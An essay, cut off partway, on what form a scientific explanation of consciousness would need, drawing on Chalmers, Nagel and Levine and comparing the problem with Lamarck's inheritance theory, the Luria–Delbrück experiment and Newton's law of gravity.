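# What a scientific theory of consciousness would have to look like, and whether its form can be known in advance

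## The question: what kind of answer is being asked for?

The problem of consciousness is to explain how and why some physical things, at least human brains, have experiences. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and neuroscientists and psychologists now offer theories too. They disagree about which theory is right and, more unusually, about what form a correct theory would take. Some doubt that anyone can yet say what that form would be.

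People use the word "consciousness" for several things, including being awake, paying attention and being able to report what is on one's mind. The difficulty lies in explaining *experience*. When someone sips coffee, molecules bind to receptors in the mouth and nose, signals travel to the brain, and the drinker recognises the taste and perhaps reaches for the sugar. The coffee also tastes a certain way to the drinker. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel offered a definition that writers with very different views have since adopted: an organism is conscious if there is something it is like, for that organism, to be it.

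In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers (1995) divided the questions about consciousness into easy and hard. The *easy problems* concern what the mind does, such as how a person tells one stimulus from another, brings information together, attends, controls behaviour and reports on their own mental states. Chalmers expects them to take a century or two of difficult work, but he calls them easy because we know what would count as a solution. For example, finding the neural or computational mechanism that produces people's reports of their mental states would fully explain how they make those reports.

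The *hard problem* is why doing these things comes with experience at all. Even if neuroscientists could fully explain how the coffee drinker detects, recognises and describes the taste, one could still ask why all that processing does not go on "in the dark", as Chalmers puts it, with no taste for anyone. He compares this with asking how DNA is a gene. Being a gene is just storing and transmitting hereditary information, so someone who accepts that DNA does this but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". Chalmers argues that someone who accepts the full account of detection and report can ask why experience goes with it without misunderstanding the word "experience".

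The *explanatory gap* is the missing step between a full physical description of the brain and the fact that experience is present. Joseph Levine introduced the term in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) by comparing two *identities*, or claims that two descriptions pick out one thing. If heat is the motion of molecules, physics and chemistry explain how heat does everything we already knew it did, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand. If pain is the firing of C-fibres (nerve fibres that carry pain signals), we learn how an injury makes us pull away, but not why the firing feels the way pain does. Levine claims that our understanding has this gap even if pain is nothing more than the firing.

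A *zombie* is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. It would praise a cup of coffee just as the person would, but without experiencing the taste. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023) credits the idea to a 1974 work by Kirk. If such a duplicate is even conceivable, whether or not any exists, we cannot tell from a physical description alone that experience is present. Nagel made a related point in the same year with robots that behave like people but feel nothing. He added that such robots may be impossible, but that if so, we could not discover this merely by analysing the concept of experience.

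### Lacking a theory, and not knowing what one would be like

When people say "we can't explain consciousness", they may mean that nobody has found the right theory or that nobody knows what a right theory would be like. These complaints are often confused, but they call for different responses. Lacking a theory is common in science. Researchers who cannot yet explain why people wake up still know that they are looking for some physiological process that makes the sleeper responsive again, so they can sensibly ask for more data and better instruments. They would not know which data to ask for if they could not say what would count as an answer.

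Nagel's complaint in 1974 was more radical. He wrote that we have "at present no conception" of what it would be to explain the physical nature of a mental phenomenon. His reason was that successful reductions move away from how things appear to us. When physicists explain lightning, they replace how it appears to human senses with a description that a Martian without eyes could follow. They can leave out the look of the flash because there is more to lightning than its look. With experience, how things look or taste to the subject is what needs explaining, so moving away from the subject's point of view seems to move us away from what we want to explain.

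Nagel did not conclude that physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, is false. He compared it to the claim that matter is energy, made by one of the earliest Greek philosophers. The claim would have been true, but the philosopher would have had no idea how it could be. We can even have good evidence for a claim like this. Someone who locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later has reason to believe that the caterpillar became the butterfly, without any idea how. Nagel thought that someone might devise a "new theoretical form" for the relation between mind and brain, though only in the distant future. He later made a proposal about it himself, while Colin McGinn argued that human minds cannot grasp the answer.

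Jerry Fodor, a philosopher known for the view that thinking is a kind of computation, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Reviewing McGinn's book *The Problem of Consciousness* in the London Review of Books in June 1991, he wrote that "nobody has had any good ideas about consciousness yet". He also gave a reason for thinking that the trouble starts with the question. Living things can eat, heal their wounds and reproduce, and dead things cannot, so a biologist can list what a theory of life has to explain without using the word "alive". Fodor could find no capacity that clearly depends on experience as such, and so no comparable way of stating what a theory of consciousness has to explain. There seemed to be "no way out of the problem of consciousness", he wrote, because there seemed to be no way into it. In 1992 he went further and held, as the website Closer to Truth paraphrases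 him, that we cannot explain how a material thing could be conscious, and that we do not even know what it would be like to have an idea of how.

These are reports of what two able philosophers could not conceive, which is fairly weak evidence about what there is to find. Fodor half conceded this in the 1991 review, where he observed that a good idea has sometimes transformed a problem that had looked hopeless. But both men also gave reasons, so a theorist who wants to dismiss the complaint has something specific to answer. Nagel's reason concerns the direction explanations usually take, and Fodor's concerns their target.

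### The form of an explanation

The *form* of an explanation is the kind of answer it gives, as distinct from its details. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness is based on the synchronised oscillation of neurons in the cerebral cortex, at between 35 and 75 cycles a second. A theory that named another frequency or another part of the brain would differ from theirs only in details, because it would still offer a mechanism. The form would be different if the theory held that a basic law of nature links experience to certain physical states, with no mechanism underneath. An identity, the claim that two things are one and the same, is another form. So is selection in a population, which Darwin used to explain how species change.

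Some answers fail before anyone checks whether they are true, and it helps to have a way of saying how. Call an explanation *well formed* if it meets four conditions:

1. Its proponents name a target, the fact they set out to explain.
2. They name a process that is supposed to be responsible for it.
3. If that process were real, it would yield the target.
4. Some possible finding would show the explanation to be false.

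This is a working definition for sorting cases. Philosophers of science have stricter accounts of explanation, but these conflict with one another. A theory can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit the traits their parents acquire is an example.

The word "yield" in the third condition is deliberately loose, because much of the dispute about consciousness is over how tight the connection has to be. Levine wanted the process to make the target *intelligible*, but admitted that he had no theory of intelligibility. He also considered the objection that we could accept the link between brain and experience as a brute fact. Physicists measure the strength of gravity rather than derive it from anything deeper, and few people feel that this leaves falling bodies unexplained. Levine replied that brute facts are tolerable at the most basic level of nature,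 but that consciousness occurs only in large, highly organised systems, where we expect facts to be explained in terms of the parts. That expectation is reasonable, but Levine's reply does not prove that nature meets it.

*What Is Consciousness?* (2015), an extract from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's book *Consciousness and the Social Brain*, includes a story about an answer that fails. At a magic show, a woman stands smiling in a box while the magician pushes swords through it. When a man in the audience asks his young son how they do that, the boy says it's obvious: "The magician makes it happen that way."

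The boy is right that the magician makes it happen. But he doesn't say how, so his answer doesn't explain why the woman is unhurt rather than hurt. His father couldn't refute the answer by going backstage, because it would be true whether he found a false panel or trick swords.

Graziano thinks that nearly every theory of consciousness names a source of experience without explaining how that source produces it. A passage attributed to Hippocrates makes the brain the source of our joys and griefs, which was a great discovery, but it doesn't explain how the brain produces them. Descartes, in Graziano's telling, put the mind in a special fluid and never explained how a fluid could have experiences. Graziano makes the same criticism of Crick and Koch, for whom "the oscillations in the brain do it". In an interview with Evan Nesterak, in *Rethinking Consciousness*, he said that something like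 99% of so-called theories explain nothing.

The four conditions show more precisely where Crick and Koch's proposal succeeds and where it falls short. They named a fairly specific process, and other researchers could find evidence against it. The oscillations are supposed to bind together separate pieces of information about one object, such as its colour and shape, and Chalmers suggests that the brain may well do this for information nobody is conscious of, which would count against the proposal. It falls short on the third condition because, even if the oscillations are exactly as described, nothing about them explains how they lead to experience. Chalmers and Graziano, who disagree about most of the subject, both raise this problem in nearly the same words.

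In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, a survey of the evidence on which beings are conscious, Luke Muehlhauser thinks Graziano is too harsh, since Crick and Koch do more to connect their model with particular features of experience than Graziano allows, but he agrees that they don't go far enough. He wants a theory whose details predict, fairly precisely, the specific features of experience that people know from their own case and from reliable reports. By that standard, the third condition comes in degrees, and a theory could meet it for some features of experience but not others.

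Levine also noticed a difficulty with the fourth condition. Suppose some aliens show every sign of pain but have nervous systems that work by hydraulics, with valves where we have fibres. One theorist holds that pain is the firing of C-fibres, and another holds that it is either that or the opening of those valves. They disagree about whether the aliens feel what we feel, and Levine asked what evidence could decide between them. Ordinary experiments on humans could not, because the two claims agree about humans.

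### What can anyone know beforehand?

Chalmers claims to know something about the form of the answer already. He supposes that Crick and Koch have worked out every detail of their theory, and finds that the hard question remains. He concludes more generally that, for any mental function, we cannot say in advance that explaining it will automatically explain experience. Graziano objects that Chalmers is arguing against explanations nobody has seen, and that it is "difficult to make a cogent argument against the unknown". He points out that long before 1859 naturalists suspected that one species could turn into another, but because they could imagine no mechanism, many concluded that none could be found. Darwin then described one, in which offspring vary and a harsh environment lets only some of them reproduce.

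The objection overstates Chalmers's position. He rules out only explaining experience *simply* by explaining functions. He allows that work on some function might lead researchers to the key insight, and he goes on to propose a theory of another form himself. The actual disagreement is narrower and concerns the first condition. Graziano told Nesterak that the observable phenomenon is that brains insist they are conscious. Insisting is something a brain does, so by Chalmers's classification explaining it is an easy problem, and a mechanism is the right form of answer. Chalmers, however, wants to explain the experience itself. Each man's choice of what to explain determines much about the form of an acceptable answer before any experiment is done.

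But people also revise their targets and demands when they get answers they did not expect. Which conditions on an answer can we fix in advance, and which can we recognize only once someone has found the answer? Scientists settled the four historical cases below long ago, so we can compare what people demanded at the outset with what satisfied them in the end. Four proposals about consciousness follow, each offering a different kind of answer: a basic law, an identity, a mechanism, and an account of why we believe that we are conscious.

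## Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits: a false theory that would have explained its target

In 1809 the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck argued that animals alter their bodies by what they do, that their young inherit the alterations, and that this can cause species to change over time. Biologists no longer think that giraffes got their long necks this way. But the process would have given giraffes long necks if it had been real, so the theory helps show what an explanation needs besides being true.

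### Two laws and a giraffe

In the seventh chapter of *Zoological Philosophy* (translated by Ian Johnston, 2000), Lamarck states two laws. Under the first, an animal that is still developing strengthens and enlarges any organ it uses often, while an organ it never uses weakens, shrinks and eventually disappears. Under the second, parents pass on to their young whatever they have gained or lost in this way, provided that both parents share the change.

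Lamarck gave the giraffe a single paragraph and skipped some steps, but they are easy to fill in. An animal with an ordinary neck lives in a part of Africa where the ground is dry and nearly bare of grass, so it has to eat leaves from trees and spends its days reaching up. By the law of use and disuse, its neck and front legs grow slightly longer over its lifetime than they otherwise would have. By the law of inheritance, its young are born with slightly longer necks than it was. The ground is still bare, so they reach up too and add a little more. Lamarck gave no rate, but if each generation added one millimetre and passed it on, two thousand generations would add two metres.

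Lamarck thought that dry ground could change an animal's neck only indirectly. It changes what the animal needs, which changes what the animal does, and if the need lasts, the animal forms a habit that gradually reshapes its body. He thought other naturalists had this backwards when they supposed that animals live as they do because of the parts they have.

The theory meets all four conditions for a well-formed explanation. Its target is the fit between animals' bodies and their ways of life, and its process is habitual use followed by inheritance. The process would yield the target, because anyone who accepted both laws and knew about the bare ground would expect long necks. The theory could also turn out to be false. If people made animals use a body part heavily for enough generations, and the young were still born with that part no more developed than their ancestors' was at birth, that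 would be evidence against it.

The two laws also cover many cases besides the giraffe. Moles have tiny eyes, and the proteus, a relative of the salamanders that lives in dark underwater caves, has only remnants of eyes under its skin. Lamarck argued that backboned animals sometimes lose their eyes but never their ears because sound reaches caves and burrows and light doesn't, so an animal living there stops using its eyes but keeps using its ears. This is a good argument because the law would explain why the ears survive as well as why the eyes are lost.

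The theory explains other traits less well. Lamarck explained antlers by supposing that when male deer fight in a rage, an "inner feeling" directs fluids to the head, where they produce horn or bone. It's hard to see why the fluids would produce antlers rather than a swelling. Colour is a problem too, because a moth doesn't use its brownness in a way that would make it browner. Lamarck also assumed that use improves an organ, but his theory doesn't explain why living tissue such as muscle grows with use instead of wearing out like a shoe. So the theory met the third condition well for necks and eyes, but badly for antlers.

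### What Lamarck and Darwin actually held

According to the historian Burkhardt (2013), in *Lamarck, Evolution, and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters*, Lamarck endorsed the inheritance of acquired traits but did not claim the idea as his own or give it much thought. He was prouder of the ideas that nature had produced all the forms of life one after another and that changes in behaviour come first when species change. Many naturalists of the time already believed that acquired habits could be inherited. *Who's afraid of epigenetics?* gives the example of Charles Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, who wrote about it in 1794.

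Lamarck's theory had a second cause besides habit. He believed that living things tend to become more complex, and that this tendency alone would produce a regular scale from the simplest animals to the most complex. Animals don't actually form such a scale, and Lamarck attributed the irregularities to circumstances and the habits they bring about. The historian Jessica Riskin takes the title of her book *The Power of Life* (2026) from his name for the tendency toward complexity. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she defended Lamarck against the charge of mysticism, saying that he meant a material force like those in the physics of his day and wanted an account of life that didn't appeal to God.

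This part of the theory does much worse on the four conditions. Saying that living things became more complex because they tend to become more complex is not far from saying "the magician makes it happen". Riskin's comparison with physics helps a little, since physicists also accept some tendencies without knowing what underlies them. But physicists could state how strongly two bodies attract each other and calculate an orbit from that. Lamarck had no rule for how fast complexity grows or for what the tendency would add next.

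Darwin accepted the inheritance of acquired traits, though textbooks use it to distinguish him from Lamarck. He called it the inherited effects of use and disuse, and Riskin told Carroll that it appears in every edition of *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin added natural selection as a further cause of evolution, one he thought more important.

Riskin also wants to rehabilitate Lamarck. Her book ends with the sentence "Lamarck was right". In *What Lamarck's Giraffe Got Right*, Riskin (2026) explains that she means animals help to shape the course of evolution by what they do. She cites work on epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on chemical groups, on or around the DNA, that affect how the body uses its genes. Penny (2015), in *Epigenetics, Darwin, and Lamarck*, thinks it unhelpful to call this research neo-Lamarckian, and misleading to credit early writers with modern ideas. Much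 of Riskin's claim is compatible with natural selection, because an animal that starts browsing on trees changes which neck lengths are useful. It doesn't follow that stretching lengthens the necks of the animal's young. Riskin and some biologist colleagues have begun looking for epigenetic differences between giraffes and okapis, but she says the work is at a very early stage.

### Darwin's gemmules and Galton's rabbits

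Lamarck's law of inheritance doesn't explain how stretching a giraffe's neck could affect the egg or sperm from which its young grow. Darwin proposed a mechanism in 1868, which he called *pangenesis*. He suggested that the parts of the body throw off minute granules, or *gemmules*, that "circulate freely throughout the system" (quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project). The gemmules gather in the reproductive organs and later develop into parts like the ones they came from. If use had altered a part of the body, its gemmules would pass the alteration to the young.

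Darwin's cousin Francis Galton reasoned that if gemmules circulate, they should be in the blood. To test this, he connected the blood vessels of purebred silver-grey rabbits to those of common lop-eared rabbits, so that much of the silver-greys' blood came from the other breed. He then mated the silver-greys with each other. If the blood had carried gemmules, some of the young should have shown lop-eared traits. According to *The Criticisms of Pangenesis* (2018), none did, and Galton concluded that the hypothesis was wrong.

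Darwin replied in *Pangenesis*, a letter that *Nature* printed on 27 April 1871. He protested that his chapter had never mentioned blood and that he had also applied the hypothesis to plants, which have none. Galton, in a letter to Darwin two days earlier, pointed to the passages that had led him to think otherwise, including one about "the steady circulation of fluids throughout the body". Darwin admitted that pangenesis had many vulnerable points, but he did not think it had yet "received its death blow".

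Galton had read Darwin in the natural way, but Darwin's reply was fair. Darwin had never committed himself to a route, so Galton could rule out only one of the possible routes. A theory can therefore meet the fourth condition in principle and still be hard to refute in practice, if its author has left the relevant detail unspecified. Even refuting pangenesis would not have refuted the law of inheritance, since something other than gemmules might have carried the changes.

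### Weismann's mice

The German biologist August Weismann attacked the law of inheritance by proposing that the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the *germ line*, are separate from the body's other cells, and that only the germ line contributes to the next generation. If he was right, a change in an animal's neck could not be passed to its young. *Lamarck and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters*, a university course text, describes the fierce debate that followed, which lasted until biologists better understood how embryos develop.

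Weismann is better known for cutting the tails off mice for several generations and finding that their young still had normal tails. The experiment is a poor refutation of Lamarck, though biology textbooks still present it as one. Riskin told Carroll that neither Lamarck nor Darwin believed that amputations were inherited. She said Weismann knew this and aimed the experiment at the popular version of the idea.

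Lamarck thought that disuse slowly weakens an organ that the animal still has, over many generations. His law of use and disuse therefore doesn't apply to a mouse that has lost its tail, even though it can no longer use one. He could have predicted normal tails in the offspring as confidently as Weismann did, so the experiment doesn't count against him.

A fairer experiment would put a population into a new environment for many generations and check whether the young start life with helpful changes never seen in the population before. According to the course text, biologists tried this with many species and never saw this happen, and this repeated failure was the real reason the theory declined. The evidence is good, but Lamarck held that the changes are usually too slow for people to notice, so a determined supporter could always ask for more generations.

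### A test with bacteria

The wait is much shorter with bacteria. In broth, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 19 minutes. In the 1940s, the inheritance of acquired traits also looked most plausible in bacteria. A virus that attacks *E. coli* kills nearly all of the bacteria in a large culture, but a few survive, and their descendants resist the virus too. Many biologists concluded that contact with the virus had made the survivors resistant. Others suspected that chance mutations had already made them resistant, and that the virus had only killed the rest.

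Testing the survivors' descendants can't settle this, because they would be resistant either way. And at the time, the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück (1943) described an indirect test. Luria did the experiments and Delbrück did the mathematics. Luria grew many separate cultures, each from at most a few hundred bacteria, then spread samples on plates covered with virus and counted the colonies that grew. The two hypotheses lead to different patterns in the counts.

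If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. The number of resistant colonies should then vary between cultures only by chance, following a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If the mean were 10, nearly all cultures would have between about 4 and 16.

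Now suppose that resistance comes from chance mutations while the culture is growing. A bacterium that mutates just before the virus arrives adds one resistant cell. One that mutates seven divisions earlier adds 2⁷ = 128, because all its descendants inherit the mutation. Early mutations are rare, since the culture then has few bacteria. Most cultures should therefore have few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should have a huge number. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually pays out less than the player puts in but occasionally pays a jackpot. The variance should be far larger than the mean.

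Luria also took ten samples from a single culture, to check that his way of counting did not itself produce big swings.

| Source of the samples | Resistant colonies | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One culture, sampled ten times | 14, 15, 13, 21, 15, 14, 26, 16, 20, 13 | 16.7 | 15 |
| Twenty separate cultures | 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0, 35 | 11.35 | 694 |

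In the ten samples from one culture, the variance was close to the mean, so the counting was sound. In the twenty separate cultures, it was about sixty times the mean. Eleven cultures had no resistant colonies, and three had 206 of the 227 colonies between them. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, the chance of finding none in a given culture would have been about 1 in 85,000. Luria and Delbrück's earlier measurements of the proportion of resistant bacteria had varied so much from day to day that the work seemed impossible to reproduce. They eventually realised that the mutation hypothesis predicts this variation.

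Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, found that the 1943 data don't rule out some inheritance of acquired resistance. The 1943 paper compared only two possibilities, that all resistance comes from earlier mutations and that all of it comes from contact with the virus. Holmes and colleagues also tested a mixture of the two, using the two largest experiments, with 100 and 87 cultures. Contact alone clearly failed, but the mixture did about as well as mutation alone, even after they penalised it for being more complicated. Neither fitted one of the two experiments well. Biologists now know that acquired resistance can be inherited. With a system called CRISPR, some bacteria store pieces of an attacking virus's DNA and pass them on to their descendants, which can then recognise the virus.

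Luria and Delbrück tested the broader idea that an organism's surroundings cause helpful changes, which its offspring then inherit. In their cultures, most of the helpful changes had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus. The experiment didn't test Lamarck's law of use and disuse, because bacteria have no habits in his sense.

### Sorting a population

The bacteria also show how natural selection differs in form from Lamarck's explanation. Before the virus arrives, nearly every bacterium in the culture is sensitive to it. A day or so later, the culture consists of resistant ones. If the mutations came first, the culture changed because most of the bacteria died and the descendants of a few replaced them, not because the virus made any bacterium resistant.

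Giraffes can change in the same way. Some have slightly longer necks than others, for reasons unconnected with the height of the trees. Suppose one giraffe in a hundred has a longer neck, these giraffes reach more food and so leave 10% more young than the others, and the young take after their parents. After 49 generations, the longer-necked giraffes will outnumber the rest, although no giraffe has lengthened its neck by stretching. In Lamarck's explanation, the species changes because each giraffe's neck changes during its life and these changes add up over generations.

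Darwin's theory differed in form from Lamarck's, and it also changed the question from how necks got longer to which animals left descendants. Lamarck could explain a particular giraffe's long neck by saying that it and its ancestors stretched. Selection explains less about that giraffe, since the immediate answer is just that its parents had long necks. It does explain why the giraffes now alive are mostly the offspring of long-necked ones.

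Selection also explains cases that gave Lamarck trouble. Birds eat the moths they can see, so brown moths can become common on brown bark without doing anything to become brown. Selection can even explain why use improves an organ, which Lamarck had to assume, since animals whose muscles grew with exercise could outrun or outfight those whose muscles wore down. Selection and the inheritance of acquired traits are compatible explanations, and Darwin combined them.

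### What could anyone have specified in 1809?

Immanuel Kant had thought that people would never have an explanation of this kind. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) he wrote that it was absurd for human beings even to hope for another Newton, who would explain how natural laws that no intention had arranged could produce a blade of grass. Each part of a living thing seems to exist for the sake of the others, and Kant held that we can make sense of such an arrangement only by thinking of it as having a purpose. He didn't conclude that a purpose was really at work, but he thought it would be presumptuous to claim that nature could not have done without one. His claim was about the limits of human understanding, like McGinn's claim about consciousness.

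Nineteen years later, Lamarck imagined the wind or something else carrying a seed of meadow grass up to a dry, rocky, exposed place. The plant that grew there would be undernourished, and if its descendants stayed there, they would become a distinct race, small and oddly proportioned. Lamarck was wrong about how plants inherit, but his story is easy to understand, and it showed that people could at least conceive of living things coming to differ without anyone planning it.

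Kant was partly right. Nobody has derived a blade of grass from the laws of motion, as Newton derived the orbits of planets. Selection also needs organisms that already reproduce and vary, so it can't explain the first ones. But Kant did not foresee an explanation that started from a varied population whose members leave different numbers of offspring, rather than from an intention or the laws of motion.

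Someone in 1809 could have correctly described much of what the right theory of living things would have to be like. It would have to explain why animals' parts suit the way they live and why some animals have useless remnants, such as buried eyes. It would also have to include some way for the young to take after their parents and allow for an enormous amount of time.

But the same person would probably have added that the theory must explain how an animal's needs bring about the right changes in its body. This requirement assumes a process in which needs cause the changes, though it would have looked like part of the target because the match between needs and bodies is what makes the giraffe so striking. Lamarck's theory meets it and natural selection does not, because mutations occur whether or not they would be useful. Applied strictly, the list would have favoured the false theory over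 the true one.

People kept making this demand after Darwin had published his alternative. The course text describes a group of mostly American biologists, the neo-Lamarckians, who thought that variation had to be directed towards what an animal needed. One of them, Alpheus Hyatt, argued in 1884 that straight-shelled sea animals had given rise to the coiled nautiluses and ammonites through their efforts to live in new habitats. The neo-Lamarckians also doubted that selection had had enough time. This objection was more reasonable, since physicists then believed the Earth was much younger than it is. The objection disappeared once physicists understood radioactivity.

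The right form of theory could also have been stated with the concepts of 1809. Lamarck discussed greyhounds and fantail pigeons, and attributed such breeds to changes in food, climate and habits, followed in the case of dogs by crossing. Darwin began the *Origin* with domestic breeds too, especially pigeons, but he focused on how breeders choose which birds mate. Both men knew that animals vary and that breeders keep pigeons. With hindsight, it seems a short step from a breeder's choice of mates to a dry season affecting which animals survive, but Lamarck, a capable naturalist, did not take it.

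Lamarck's example is only a partial analogy for consciousness. It suggests caution about requirements that seem to follow from what is being explained. Levine's demand that a theory make the link between brain and experience intelligible might be a condition on any good answer, or it might be like the demand that an organism's needs direct its variation, which seemed just as natural. We can't tell which from Lamarck's example. The example also suggests that a false theory can be worth having if it is definite enough for experiments to count against it, as integrated information theory is on some points.

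The analogy fails on the third condition. Lamarck's critics doubted that giraffes pass on the results of stretching, but they could see that long necks would follow if giraffes did. A neck is a structure with a use, and Chalmers would count explaining it among the easy problems. With consciousness, people who agree on every detail of a proposed brain process still disagree about whether it would produce experience.

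## Newton's gravity: a law accepted without the mechanism that critics demanded

Lamarck described a process that is easy to understand but doesn't occur. More than a century earlier, Isaac Newton had done nearly the opposite when he published a law, in 1687, giving the strength of the attraction between any two bodies. He used it to calculate the motions of planets, comets and tides, but he did not say what makes bodies attract each other. Some of the best scientists in Europe concluded that he had left gravity unexplained, and two neuroscientists now make much the same complaint about theories of consciousness.

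### Bodies pushing on bodies

Many seventeenth-century philosophers held that one body can change another's motion only by touching it, a view historians call the *mechanical philosophy*. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens applied it to falling bodies in a discourse of 1690, included in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXI. Cosmologie*. He thought an intelligible explanation of weight could use only the sizes, shapes and motions of bodies. Earlier writers had said that heavy things fall because of a quality inside them, but Huygens considered this an obscure principle, not a cause.

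His own explanation, which met the standard, was that a very fine fluid whirls around the Earth. Anything moving in a circle tends to fly outwards, but surrounding matter holds the fluid in. A stone doesn't whirl with the fluid, so as the fluid presses outwards it forces the stone towards the centre, much as a cork moves to the middle of a spinning jar of water.

Descartes had explained the planets' orbits by similar whirlpools, or *vortices*, around the Sun, and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his own version in 1689. These explanations were well formed. Such a fluid would carry the planets round in the same direction, as we observe. But as Newton pointed out, they fitted the details badly. A planet speeds up as it nears the Sun, so that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To carry it like that, the fluid at twice the distance would have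 to take four times as long to go round. Yet a planet at twice another's distance takes only about 2.8 times as long, so one whirlpool can't produce both patterns. Comets also cross the heavens in all directions, and no current seems to deflect them.

### What Newton did and did not claim

Newton's law is short. If two bodies have masses m₁ and m₂, and their centres are a distance r apart, the force between them is

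F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a number that physicists measure. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The formula contains nothing about what lies between the bodies or passes from one to the other. It therefore allows for *action at a distance*, in which one body affects another across empty space.

Huygens told Leibniz in 1690 that Newton's principle of attraction seemed absurd to him. In the same letter, published in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome IX. Correspondance 1685-1690* (1901), he wondered how Newton could have done so many difficult calculations based on nothing else. Leibniz wrote to Huygens that year that he was surprised Newton hadn't tried to explain the law, and he suggested an explanation himself. If attraction spreads out in rays, as light does from a lamp, then at twice the distance it covers four times the area and is a quarter as strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia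 of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* describes Leibniz's later attacks, in which he called gravity an "occult quality", meaning a hidden power beyond our understanding, and a "perpetual miracle".

Newton seems to have partly agreed with his critics. In a February 1693 letter to the theologian Richard Bentley (transcribed by the Newton Project), he called it "so great an absurdity" to suppose that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the force. He thought some agent must cause gravity, but left it to his readers to decide whether that agent was material. Scholars disagree about what he was rejecting. Some think he denied only that attraction is essential to matter, which would allow that God gave bodies the power to act at a distance. *Gravity and De gravitatione* (2011) argues that Newton did believe in action at a distance, and that historians have given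 one letter more weight than everything else he wrote on the subject.

Newton was more guarded in print. In the *'General Scholium' from the Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, an essay he added to the book's second edition in 1713, he admitted that he had not discovered the cause of gravity and would "frame no hypothesis" about it. For his purposes "it is enough, that gravity does really exist" and that it acts by laws that account for the motions of the heavens and the sea. He didn't forbid others to look for a cause. In 1693 he had told Leibniz that he wouldn't object if someone explained gravity by a fine kind of matter, provided it didn't disturb the planets and comets.

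Newton also questioned the mechanical standard itself, in a reply to Leibniz that he never published. Mechanical explanations take for granted that bodies are hard and occupy space, he argued, and nobody had explained hardness mechanically. If gravity was occult for lack of a mechanism, hardness was occult too. He added that Leibniz would hardly call thinking mechanical. The point about hardness has held up, because physicists now explain why solid things don't pass through each other by the electrical forces and quantum rules that keep the electrons of neighbouring atoms apart. Huygens had wanted the reverse, an explanation of forces in terms of bodies pushing on one another.

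The philosopher John Locke had written that bodies act on each other only by impulse, but Newton's book persuaded him to withdraw the claim. He still couldn't conceive how distant bodies attract each other, but he thought experience showed that they do, and that philosophers should therefore accept attraction as a principle even though it was "inexplicable by us".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*, opposition from Huygens and Leibniz delayed Newton's influence on the Continent. The historian Merz (1906) describes a lasting split among physicists. Some took attraction as their starting point and worked out its consequences, while others, including Michael Faraday in the nineteenth century, kept looking for a mechanism behind it.

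### The Moon test

Physicists who had doubts about the cause of gravity could still check Newton's calculations. One calculation in *The Mathematical Principles* tests whether the same force keeps the Moon in its orbit and makes a stone fall.

A body that goes round a circle of radius r in time T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². Astronomers had found that T² is proportional to r³, both for the planets and for Jupiter's moons. The acceleration is therefore proportional to r/r³, which is 1/r². Suppose the same is true of the Earth's gravity. A stone at the surface is one Earth radius from the Earth's centre, and the Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so gravity at the Moon should be 1/60², or 1/3600, of its strength here. Falling bodies at the surface accelerate at 9.81 m/s², so the prediction is

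9.81 / 3600 = 0.00273 m/s².

The Moon's actual acceleration comes from its orbit, without any reference to stones. Sixty Earth radii are about 382 million metres, and the Moon goes round in 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, or 2,360,580 seconds. This gives

4π² × 382,000,000 / 2,360,580² = 0.00271 m/s².

The figures agree to within 1%. An exact match would be surprising, since 60 is a rounded distance and the calculation treats the Earth as standing still.

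Newton imagined someone stopping the Moon and letting it drop, and calculated that it would fall about 15 Paris feet (4.9 metres) in the first minute. A stone near the ground falls that far in the first second. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so falling for sixty times as long exactly offsets a force 3600 times weaker. He also considered whether weight and the force holding the Moon in orbit might be two separate forces that happened to match. Both would then act on a stone, and it would fall 30 feet in the first second instead of 15.

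### How Einstein replaced the force

In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained gravity without a force. According to the theory, matter and energy curve *spacetime*, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path available. Two people who set out due north from different points on the equator will meet at the North Pole, although neither ever turns towards the other, because the Earth's surface is curved. Similarly, the Moon goes round the Earth because spacetime is curved, without anything pulling it.

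In general relativity, changes in the curvature of spacetime spread from each region to the next at the speed of light, so nothing acts at a distance. A feather and a lump of gold fall equally fast in a vacuum because a falling object's path depends on the spacetime and not on the object, a fact Newton had to accept without explanation. The theory also correctly predicted Mercury's orbit, where Newton's law was slightly off.

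Huygens and Leibniz were therefore right that something conveys gravity from place to place, but wrong that it works by bodies pushing on bodies. Anyone who had refused to use Newton's law until someone supplied such a mechanism would still not be using it.

### Are theories of consciousness only laws?

Schurger and Graziano (2022) use this history in *Consciousness explained or described?* to distinguish laws from theories. They define a law as a description of how things go and a theory as an explanation of why. Either can be true or false, and both can yield predictions. They count Newton's formula as a law and Einstein's account as the first true theory of gravity. In their everyday example, it is true and useful to know that heating milk reduces the risk of disease, but the explanation is that heat kills the microorganisms responsible.

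They argue that most theories of consciousness are really proposed laws, since each tells us when experience occurs and not why. They discuss three:

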